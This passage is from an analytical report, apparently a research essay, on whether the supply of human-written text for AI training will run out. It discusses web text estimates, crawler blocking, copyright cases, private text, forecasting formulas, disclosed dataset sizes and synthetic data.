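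That is less than a third of the published estimate and just below its interval. It could be too high, since Reflection chose some of its pages for their value and a larger collection would contain more duplicates. It could also be too low. Keeping all the English and technical text that passed Reflection's rules, regardless of score, would raise it to about 160 trillion tokens. Assuming an index of 400 billion pages, the figure from Google's antitrust trial, would raise it further. With filters like those developers now use, 100 to 200 trillion tokens looks more likely than 300 trillion. The ensembling methods that Kim and colleagues tested could more than make up the difference, if they work at that scale and developers can afford the computation.

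## Text that exists but may not be used

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate includes all public text, even text whose owners refuse to let AI developers use it. Removing sites that block AI crawlers shrank two large web datasets by only 4% and 8%. Developers could lose much more text if courts enforce websites' terms of service or rule against training on copyrighted work. Private posts, messages and emails may contain more text than the indexed web, but developers can obtain very little of it.

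### Requests to crawlers

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of 12 million websites had such a file with at least one instruction. AI companies give their crawlers names, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, so a site can disallow one company's crawler and allow another's.

Obeying the file is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026) cites evidence from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. To keep out a crawler that ignores the file, a site has to block the connection, for example with a firewall.

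Terms of service can express conditions that robots.txt cannot, such as permission for research but not for commercial use. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but violating them may give the owner grounds to sue.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited both kinds of restriction for about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 3,950 were the domains with the most tokens, and 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three datasets. The researchers used archived copies of the sites' files from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted by robots.txt if the file completely shut out a crawler from at least one of seven organizations.

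By that measure, the restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted 43% of the tokens in C4, 53% in RefinedWeb and 52% in Dolma. The margins of error for these figures are 15 points for C4 and Dolma and 30 points for RefinedWeb.

The robots.txt figures overstate what any single developer lost because they count text as restricted if the site blocked even one crawler. Among C4's largest domains, site owners blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. Some of the difference was accidental. On 4.5% of websites, robots.txt listed Anthropic crawlers that the company does not recognize but omitted ClaudeBot, the one it uses.

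More recent studies count sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 569 startup sites.

| Sites | Date | Restriction | Share of sites |
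|---|---|---|---|
| Top million | August to September 2025 | Fully block GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Top 100,000 | August to September 2025 | Fully block GPTBot | 13.4% |
| Top thousand | August to September 2025 | Fully block GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Zyte's sample | 2026 | Mention any AI crawler | 13.7% |
| Newspapers in Zyte's sample | 2026 | Disallow a named AI crawler from at least some pages | 64% |
| Startups | October 2026 | Block at least one AI training crawler | 3.2% |

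The differences make commercial sense, because newspapers sell their text and startups want to be found. Popular sites also tend to have more text, so the share of tokens behind blocks is probably higher than the share of sites with blocks.

Blocking also changes what kind of text remains. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds that reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Developers who obey robots.txt will therefore collect a less reliable mix of news unless they filter for reliability.

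### Text already collected

Blocking a crawler does not remove pages it has already copied. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, so its archive still contains text from sites that have since blocked it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every FineWeb-Edu page whose site blocked at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the dataset's tokens by 8%. Longpre and colleagues had forecast a loss of 7% to 11% from their own three datasets by April 2025.

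*Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers, a group of Swiss institutions, voluntarily applied current blocks to every crawl since 2013. This reduced the model's English text from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, and its multilingual text from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did the same for the model's successor. Developers who keep their old copies have an advantage over newcomers who obey the blocks now in place.

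Deleting a site's pages from a dataset leaves some of its text behind, because other sites republish it. Fan and colleagues found passages of 50 consecutive words or word pieces that matched New York Times articles in 0.354% of FineWeb-Edu documents before the deletion and 0.267% after it.

They also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.5 with all the sites and 42.8 without those that blocked crawlers. Excluding 1,158 news publishers as well removed another 4% of tokens, and the score was 42.6. In medicine, however, models did worse without the major publishers that had opted out.

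These results show that removing the blocked sites did little harm to the mix of text. The experiments did not test the effect of having less text, because each model used only about 2% of the dataset, so none came close to running out.

### Paying for access

Websites can also block crawlers to bargain for payment. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced a scheme that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page and turn away those that do not pay. Such schemes would make blocked text available again, but only to developers who can afford it. At a tenth of a cent per page, ten billion pages would cost $10 million, which is probably too much for a university but easily affordable for a large laboratory.

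Licensing deals also limit who may use text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* notes that some news sites block all the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner has a license. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. If Reddit has about 600 billion tokens, as Villalobos and colleagues estimate, that is about $100 a year per million tokens.

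A license adds to the stock of training data only if the text was previously unavailable. Much of Reddit was already in public datasets, so its licensing deal with Google mainly gave Google a legal right to the text and a convenient way to get it.

### Copyright

In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges decide each case on its facts, including whether the copying harms the market for the original. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of November 5, 2026, the courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work qualifies as fair use.

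Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on the use of books to train AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library. He held that training was fair use but that keeping the pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not shown that its models hurt the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence could win.

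Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The remaining claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained and stored the books, although Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At 120,000 tokens per book, that is about $25,000 per million tokens for 60 billion tokens, or 250 times the yearly rate for Reddit.

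At $3,000 each, all 180 million books ever published would cost $540 billion. But the same judge allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, 10 million books would supply 1.2 trillion tokens for $200 million. The ruling therefore made books harder to get for free but left a legal way to obtain them. Books matter to the total supply because they contain about 21 trillion tokens, most of which are missing from web datasets.

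The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a rival search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Mills interprets the ruling as denying fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Under that reading, fair use would not cover most news, books and academic articles.

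That interpretation is probably too broad. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending suits. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues that the analysis threatens generative AI developers anyway. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling binds only federal courts in a few eastern states, and most of the major suits against AI developers are in California and New York.

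Fairly little news text is at stake. If every news publisher on Fan and colleagues' list won the right to keep its articles out of training data, a dataset like FineWeb-Edu would lose about 0.2 trillion tokens beyond those already blocked. Canadian publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, and Mills reports that they accuse it of bypassing technical protections, among other claims. If such claims succeed, evading a block could be illegal even where training on the text is fair use.

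A ruling that all training requires permission would have a much larger effect, because nearly everything people write online is under copyright. The Common Pile, a 2025 collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, contains 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens. Developers could find more such text, but probably far less than the tens of trillions of tokens they now train on.

The European Union has a clearer rule. Under Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that use, for example in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and the accompanying code of practice commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. The Apertus result, a loss of 0.4 trillion English tokens and about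 2 trillion in other languages, is the best available measure of how much text developers lose by complying.

### Private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms collectively contain about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps contain about the same number. The combined total is about four times their estimate for the indexed web.

The figure for platforms rests on dividing the text on each of four sites by that site's share of web traffic. Repeating the calculation with their stated inputs gives lower figures for every site. All amounts are in trillions of tokens:

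| Platform | Text per year, published | Text per year, recalculated | Whole web, published | Whole web, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10 | 6.8 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 580 | 185 to 370 |
| Twitter | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1,370 | 920 |
| Reddit | 0.075 | 0.005 | 140 | 8 |

Facebook's 3 billion users each write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month, or 6.8 trillion tokens a year in total, but Villalobos and colleagues give 10 trillion. For Instagram, they convert 66,000 posts a minute to about 100 million a year, which is actually the number per day. This error doesn't affect their result of 800 billion tokens a year, because 100 million posts a year would contain less than 2 billion. Even at 100 million posts a day, though, 800 billion is too high for posts of 8 to 16 tokens.

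The error for Reddit is probably in the daily counts of posts and comments. Pushshift, the Reddit archive from which the paper takes its average lengths, had about 5.6 billion comments by April 2019. At the stated 500,000 a day, that many comments would have taken more than 30 years to write, so the published yearly total may be more accurate than the daily counts.

The published estimates for the whole web range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. Recalculating the other three lowers the mean to about 510 trillion if Reddit's published figure is kept, or 250 trillion if its daily counts are right.

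The choice of method matters more than any of these errors. Even by the published figures, the four sites contain only about 126 trillion tokens. The rest of the quadrillion comes from assuming that a site's share of traffic equals its share of text, and the wide range of results gives little support for that assumption. The method also estimates text on the whole web, including pages that search engines can reach, so adding the result to an estimate of the indexed web counts some text twice.

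The mistake in converting words to tokens does matter for messages. At the corrected rate of about 260 trillion tokens a year, Meta's apps would accumulate a quadrillion tokens in under four years instead of six. But WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so even Meta cannot read them.

Villalobos and colleagues compare 625 trillion tokens of unique email with the stock of text on closed platforms, but the 625 trillion is one year's flow. Ten years at that rate would produce more than 6,000 trillion tokens, twice their figure for everything ever uploaded to the internet. The yearly estimate also looks too high, because it assumes 10 trillion unique emails a year, or five to six a day from each of the roughly 5 billion people online.

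Correcting the email and messaging errors would add thousands of trillions of tokens to the total for private text, but very little to the usable supply. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use much of this text, because doing so would violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. They also expect social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages, and point out that competing companies control the platforms. They calculate that even if one developer could use all of it, the shortage would come only about a year and a half later.

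### Is access the tighter limit?

The answer depends mainly on whether terms of service become enforceable. Reflection's filters would yield about 29 trillion unique usable tokens from an index of 250 billion pages. The next table applies the losses that researchers measured in other datasets to that total:

| Restriction | Share lost | Tokens lost, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler blocks, at the multilingual rate | 4% | 1.2 |
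| Crawler blocks, at the English rate | 8% | 2.3 |
| Crawler blocks at the English rate, and all listed news publishers | 12% | 3.4 |
| Terms of service | 43% to 53% | 12 to 15 |

Crawler blocks alone therefore remove much less text than quality filtering, which removed 82% of Reflection's deduplicated English and technical text. Enforcing terms of service would roughly halve the supply, but this is still smaller than the uncertainty in the size of the indexed web, where the top of Villalobos and colleagues' interval is 16 times the bottom.

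Access will probably matter more in future, for two reasons. Restrictions are most common on the large, actively maintained sites that supply much of the best text. They also affect new pages most, because developers can keep copies of old ones. If these sites shut out all AI crawlers, developers could still train on what the sites published before 2023 but would have to pay for later text or do without it.

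Access also differs greatly between companies. Longpre and colleagues found that the largest domains in C4 block Google's search crawler from only 1.0% of tokens, because few sites are willing to disappear from search results. Press Gazette reports that Google uses the same crawler for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, so publishers cannot refuse one use and allow the other.

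Publishers can ask Google not to train its AI products outside search on their text, but this does not stop every part of the company from using it. Deccan Herald describes an internal document from August 2024 showing that Google removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. This collection is too small to show that half of the web has opted out. According to The Decoder, testimony from a Google executive suggests that the search division could still use the text that Google DeepMind had to leave out.

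Some companies own text that their competitors cannot get. Google's 40 million scanned books contain roughly 5 trillion tokens. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and all the text on Facebook, public and private, comes to about 70 trillion tokens by the recalculated figures. An estimate of the text available to the whole industry can therefore be too high for a new company and too low for Google or Meta.

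## Forecasting when the text runs out

In most forecasts, text runs out when the largest training run uses as much text as the effective stock contains. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for that year is 2028. The date depends more on how fast training datasets grow than on how much text exists. The largest dataset any developer disclosed in 2025 matched the growth Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, but the largest disclosed so far in 2026 is well under half the size that growth implies.

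### The date as a formula

Let S be the effective stock and D the largest training dataset, with yearly growth rates g_S and g_D in orders of magnitude. A rate of 1 would mean growing tenfold every year. The two are equal after t years if:

D × 10^(g_D × t) = S × 10^(g_S × t)

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

t = log10(S/D) / (g_D − g_S)

In 2024, the effective stock was 300 trillion tokens by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, and the largest known dataset, Llama 3's, had 15 trillion. Datasets had been growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.4. For the stock, 0.02 orders of magnitude, or just under 5% a year, is the middle of their range of 0% to 10%. The wait is then:

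t = log10(300/15) / (0.38 − 0.02) = 1.30/0.36 = 3.6 years

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so this points to the end of 2027. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Years from April 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Stock of 30 trillion tokens | 0.8 |
| Stock of 150 trillion tokens | 2.8 |
| Stock of 3,000 trillion tokens | 6.4 |
| Stock not growing | 3.4 |
| Stock growing 10% a year | 3.8 |
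| Datasets growing by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year (1.5-fold) | 7.7 |
| Datasets growing by 0.43 (2.7-fold) | 3.2 |
| Datasets growing by 0.57 (3.7-fold) | 2.4 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock moves the date when the text runs out by 2.8 years. Assuming a stock of 150 trillion tokens, the middle of the range that current filters suggest, brings that date forward by only ten months. Halving the growth of datasets more than doubles the time until the text runs out.

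Overestimating dataset growth also shifts the forecast date more than underestimating it by the same factor. Halving the rate from 0.38 to 0.19 adds four years, while doubling it to 0.76 subtracts less than two. This helps explain why Villalobos and colleagues' 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, extends further after 2028 than before it. At the historical growth rate, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of their range, would last only until 2029. For 300 trillion tokens to last until 2032, dataset growth would have to slow to about 1.5-fold a year.

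Estimates of how fast training datasets grow differ, even within Epoch AI. Its page on dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold a year for language models, in a series that starts in 2010 with datasets of a few million words. *AI in 2030*, its September 2025 report, gives 2.7-fold for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The rate depends on which models and years a researcher includes. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Qwen3 in April 2025, the dataset sizes in Epoch AI's table grew about 2.5-fold a year.

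### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected dataset sizes in two ways. One projection continues the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year. The other starts with the computation, C, that they expect developers to have for training and calculates the dataset size, D, from the compute-optimal rule D = √(20C/6). Their final forecast is a mixture of the two, so its interval reflects uncertainty both within each method and about which one is right.

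The methods give similar results as long as computation keeps growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the amount of training text grows with the square root of computation, that implies 2.2-fold growth in text a year. If growth in computation slowed, the compute-based projection would fall below the historical trend.

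According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 paper, the stock is large enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which the researchers expected in 2028. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of that size needs about 410 trillion tokens, while a stock of 300 trillion would support only 2.7 × 10^28 operations. The larger run therefore matches the paper's figure of 400 trillion tokens rather than the summary's 300 trillion. If compute grows fivefold a year, this discrepancy changes the forecast date by only about five months.

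Overtraining brings the date forward. With a fixed amount of computation, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the text needed by √k, so the date moves by:

log10(√k) / 0.36 years

For k = 5, this is just under one year, and for k = 100 it is 2.8 years. Epoch AI reports similar results in its summary. Models would use the whole stock by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with 100-fold overtraining.

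To estimate how much overtraining to expect, Villalobos and colleagues modeled a developer who wants the highest possible profit. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the price P of each token it sells, to maximize:

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

Here, I is the number of tokens customers buy, 2N is the computation needed to produce each token, and 6ND is the computation needed for training. Customers buy more when the model is better or the price is lower. The developer must fit both training and use into a fixed amount of computation.

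The best policy depends on two exponents, r for how strongly demand responds to quality and h for how strongly it responds to price. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy is close to the compute-optimal rule. With r = 7 and h = 2, it is about fivefold overtraining. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with the budget and reaches about 100-fold at 5 × 10^25 operations. Villalobos and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the range and did not estimate them from sales data, so the results show that heavy overtraining could be profitable but not that it is likely.

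Two further points limit how much overtraining changes the forecast date. First, the historical trend already includes overtraining, because Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were a result of it, so only the compute-based projection needs correcting. Second, developers overtrain small models most heavily, usually on text they have already collected for a larger model. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model on 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount of text, but this was the same 36 trillion tokens it used for the largest.

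### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, published their first forecast in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. They made separate forecasts for high-quality text, such as books, papers and selected web pages, and for low-quality text, which included everything else that people write online. The next table compares them with the 2024 forecast, converting words to tokens at 0.8 words per token:

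| | High-quality text, 2022 | Low-quality text, 2022 | Public text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, in trillions of tokens | 11 | 930 | 300, with repetition |
| Largest dataset, in trillions of tokens | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Dataset growth per year | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Median year, historical trend | 2024 | 2032 | 2028, both methods combined |
| Median year, compute-based | 2024 | 2040 | |

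The 2024 forecast falls between the two earlier ones because it counts ordinary web pages but only the better ones.

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was accurate on its own terms. Its median date by the historical trend was mid-2024, and Llama 3 passed 11 trillion tokens in April of that year. But two discrepancies seem to have offset each other. Putting the 2022 paper's central inputs into the formula gives late 2025 instead of mid-2024. Datasets then grew about twice as fast as Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, from 2.5 trillion tokens in October 2022 to 15 trillion in April 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year.

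Models kept improving after datasets passed the limit because developers had switched to filtered web pages, and the limit did not cover most of those pages. A forecast that gets the date right can therefore still be of little use for predicting what happens next.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%, a figure that came from a poll of Epoch AI staff. They did not predict that AI progress would stop in 2024, and they described their assumptions as unrealistic because those assumptions left out improvements in data efficiency.

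### Later updates by Epoch AI

A study of limits to scaling that Epoch AI published later in 2024 put the "data wall" for text about five years away. It compared the 15 trillion tokens in the largest known datasets with about 500 trillion on the indexed web. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times more text takes 900 times more computation, a level that would be reached in almost five years if computation grew fourfold a year. This calculation doesn't discount low-quality text or include any gain from training on the same text repeatedly.

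The same study estimated that electricity and chip supply would limit training runs to about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the text stock can provide. Epoch AI filled the gap with images and video, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens, and estimated 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens across all media. The conversion is a large source of uncertainty. One model the study mentions uses 1,024 tokens for an image, and researchers do not know how much images and video improve a model's handling of text.

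*AI in 2030* keeps the stock estimate at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that frontier models could use all of it before 2030. It also suggests that human-written datasets may grow more slowly, because developers are shifting computation to training models to reason, which requires much less human text. None of the newer research listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page from April to November 2026 revises the date.

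### Checking the trend against disclosed datasets

Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens implies 36 trillion in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. These projections can be checked against the training data sizes that some developers publish. In the next table, the 2025 figures are from Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes, and the 2026 figures are from reports on individual models, including the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026).

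| Model | Year | Tokens, in trillions | Share of that April's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 | 44% |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 | 64% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | 100% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 20% |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | 2026 | 23.5 | 27% |
| Beam | 2026 | 24 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 33 | 38% |

Alibaba released Qwen3 on April 29, 2025, a year after Llama 3, and its dataset was almost exactly the size the trend predicts. None of these 2026 models used more text than Qwen3. The trend reaches about 146 trillion tokens by December 2026, four times the size of the largest disclosed dataset.

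Epoch AI's table does contain one much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI did not disclose the size of that dataset, so the figure is probably an estimate worked out from computation. The table gives 4.9 × 10^24 operations, and the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token:

4.9 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 5.1 billion) = 160 trillion tokens

This treats all the computation as pretraining. If OpenAI spent a large part of it on training the model to reason, the dataset was smaller.

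If 36 trillion tokens is still the largest dataset in December 2026, the largest dataset will have grown 1.4-fold a year since April 2024. The stock would have grown from 300 trillion tokens to about 340 trillion. Restarting the formula from these figures gives a run-out date of 2029 if dataset growth returns to 2.4-fold a year, and 2034 if it stays at 1.4-fold. If the stock was instead 150 trillion tokens in 2024, the dates are 2028 and 2032.

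### Unique, repeated and synthetic tokens

The disclosed totals overstate how much distinct human text the models were trained on. *LLaDA MoE v2* calls its 23.5 trillion tokens "nominal". The developers drew two samples of 10 trillion tokens from the same collection, then trained on another 1 trillion tokens twice. The training data contained up to 22.5 trillion distinct tokens if the samples did not overlap, but little more than half as many if they overlapped almost completely.

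Reflection trained Beam for an average of 1.73 epochs, so its 24 trillion training tokens came from about 14 trillion unique tokens. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture, which included more than 8 trillion tokens that Arcee had generated with other models. If Arcee sampled the mixture evenly, about 10 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens were human text.

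Qwen3's total is harder to break down because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists synthetic data among its sources but does not give its share of the 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba also used a model that reads images to extract text from PDFs, which added trillions of tokens that ordinary web datasets lack. Alibaba doubled Qwen2.5's token count and expanded from 29 languages to 119. Much of the growth therefore came from sources that Alibaba had not used before.

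The forecast also mixes two ways of counting. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's dataset sizes are supposed to count unique data points, but the stock of 300 trillion tokens includes a threefold gain from repetition. If both figures count only unique text, datasets would grow from 15 trillion tokens to the full stock of 100 trillion in 2.3 years, rather than the 3.6 years forecast with repetition. Developers would then run out of new text, but they could make up for it by repeating text until the 3.6-year mark.

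Developers who depend on Common Crawl may already be short of new text of the kind they want. Reflection trained Beam on most of the web text that passed its filters, some of it more than once. Such a developer could still train on more text by accepting worse pages, more languages or more repetition. Each of these improves models less than the good text did, so a shortage would probably slow the growth of datasets long before any training run used the entire stock.

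### What the leading laboratories do not publish

The forecast is about the largest training runs, but the companies most likely to be doing them publish the least about them. Epoch AI's table has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. Most of its recent dataset sizes come from companies that release their models' parameters, and many of those companies have less computing power than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The largest disclosed dataset is therefore only a lower bound on the size of the largest dataset.

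Estimates of training computation are consistent with much larger datasets. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If xAI had used all of it for compute-optimal pretraining, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. With as much overtraining as Llama 3, it would have needed about 135 trillion. If computation grew fivefold by mid-2026, a compute-optimal run would then need about 91 trillion tokens, which is close to the trend in dataset size.

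But pretraining has probably grown more slowly than total computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Repeating GPT-4's training with 100 times more computation would take about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for months. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 500,000 chips for all its work.

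So the disclosed dataset sizes show that growth stopped among the developers who publish them, but not whether it stopped at the leading laboratories. They also do not show why it stopped, because a company would report a dataset about the same size as last year's whether it had run out of good text or preferred to use its computation for reasoning.

### Larger models on the same text

Using all the text in one training run would not end progress, because developers could keep enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the gain from adding parameters while holding the dataset at 300 trillion tokens. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, adding parameters shrinks only the term for model size. At the compute-optimal size for this dataset, about 15 trillion parameters, that term roughly equals the one for text, so the reducible loss, the part that training can lower,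 would fall by about half at most. When model and dataset grow together in compute-optimal scaling, reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.15, where C is computation, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times more computation.

Training larger models on the same data could therefore match the gains from up to two further orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation, and that progress would continue, at a falling rate, for three to six years before a plateau. Reaching the plateau would also take more computation than Epoch AI expects to be available by 2030. A run 100 times larger than the first to use all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^30 operations, 13 times Epoch AI's estimated limit for that year.

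This extrapolates from experiments with models about a thousand times smaller and assumes that developers learn nothing new about training, though they have been learning quickly. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8. They do not know how much of that gain comes from using each token more efficiently.

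Some recent models suggest that the gain per token can be large. *EMO* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model trained on 1 trillion tokens consistently did better than OLMoE, an earlier model trained on 5 trillion tokens from the same data. The paper attributes the improvement to several design changes. The new model also had twice as many total parameters (14 billion against 7 billion), so part of the gain may come from using more parameters in place of data.

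*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that a single researcher trained on 1.02 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the median for the comparison models whose developers disclose their data. Logos solved 67.5% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition and ranked second of 30 models in mathematics, but it was weak at coding, following instructions and handling long documents. About a fifth of its tokens came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, so its mathematics score does not show how well a model trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary web text would perform.

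Such improvements do not delay the date the formula gives unless developers respond by using less text. If developers keep enlarging their datasets as before, they reach the limit in the same year, but with better models.

### Statements that the data has run out

Executives and researchers have made much stronger statements than the forecasts support, usually without figures:

- In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for lack of data, as Villalobos and colleagues report.
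- In May 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a United Nations event that what mattered was "high-quality data", whether synthetic or human. PBS reported that the company had already experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data.
- In June 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of both forecasts, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck" and that without more data developers could not scale up models efficiently.
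- In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS research conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as people knew it would end.
- In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge and that this had happened "basically last year", according to SAP.

Musk's statement is false if it refers to all public text. The largest dataset that any developer disclosed in 2024 had 18 trillion tokens, while even Reflection's strict filters would leave about 29 trillion tokens from an index of 250 billion pages. The statement is closer to the truth if it refers only to the good text in Common Crawl. Musk may have known how much text xAI used, but he gave no number that anyone could check.

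Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. That is compatible with the forecasts, since a supply that grows 5% a year is nearly fixed compared with computation that grows fivefold. But it does not imply that developers had used all of the text by 2024. Amodei's 10% and the Epoch AI staff's 20% are more useful because they are about whether a shortage would slow progress, not whether one would occur.

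### Capabilities since 2025

Tests of new models indicate that a shortage of text has not stopped progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. On a new and harder set of tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

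Over almost the same period, the largest disclosed dataset did not grow. The leading laboratories, which built most of the strongest models, do not publish their dataset sizes and may have used several times more text. If their datasets did not grow either, the results would mean that models can improve very quickly without more text.

METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where a program can often check whether an answer works. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding successful attempts, which takes little human writing. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of its own from them. Models could therefore keep improving at software even if a shortage of text held them back in history, law or less common languages, where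 answers are harder to check. METR's tasks would not reveal that problem.

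## Whether synthetic data adds to the stock

Synthetic data, text that a model has written or rewritten, can supplement a fixed supply of human text, but it helps much less than the same number of new human-written tokens would. In one controlled experiment, rewriting every document 32 times helped about as much as having 50% more human text. Synthetic data has helped most in mathematics and code, where a program can check the model's work.

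Villalobos and colleagues cite a report from 2024 that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. At 0.8 words per token, that comes to:

100 billion ÷ 0.8 × 365 = 46 trillion tokens a year

This is three times the size of Llama 3's training dataset. Villalobos and colleagues also calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, so it would take roughly 5 million typists to match the output of OpenAI's models. But the volume of text does not measure how much new information it contains. If a thousand people ask a chatbot why the sky is blue, it will give the same explanation a thousand times in slightly different words.

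### Can a model's output contain new information?

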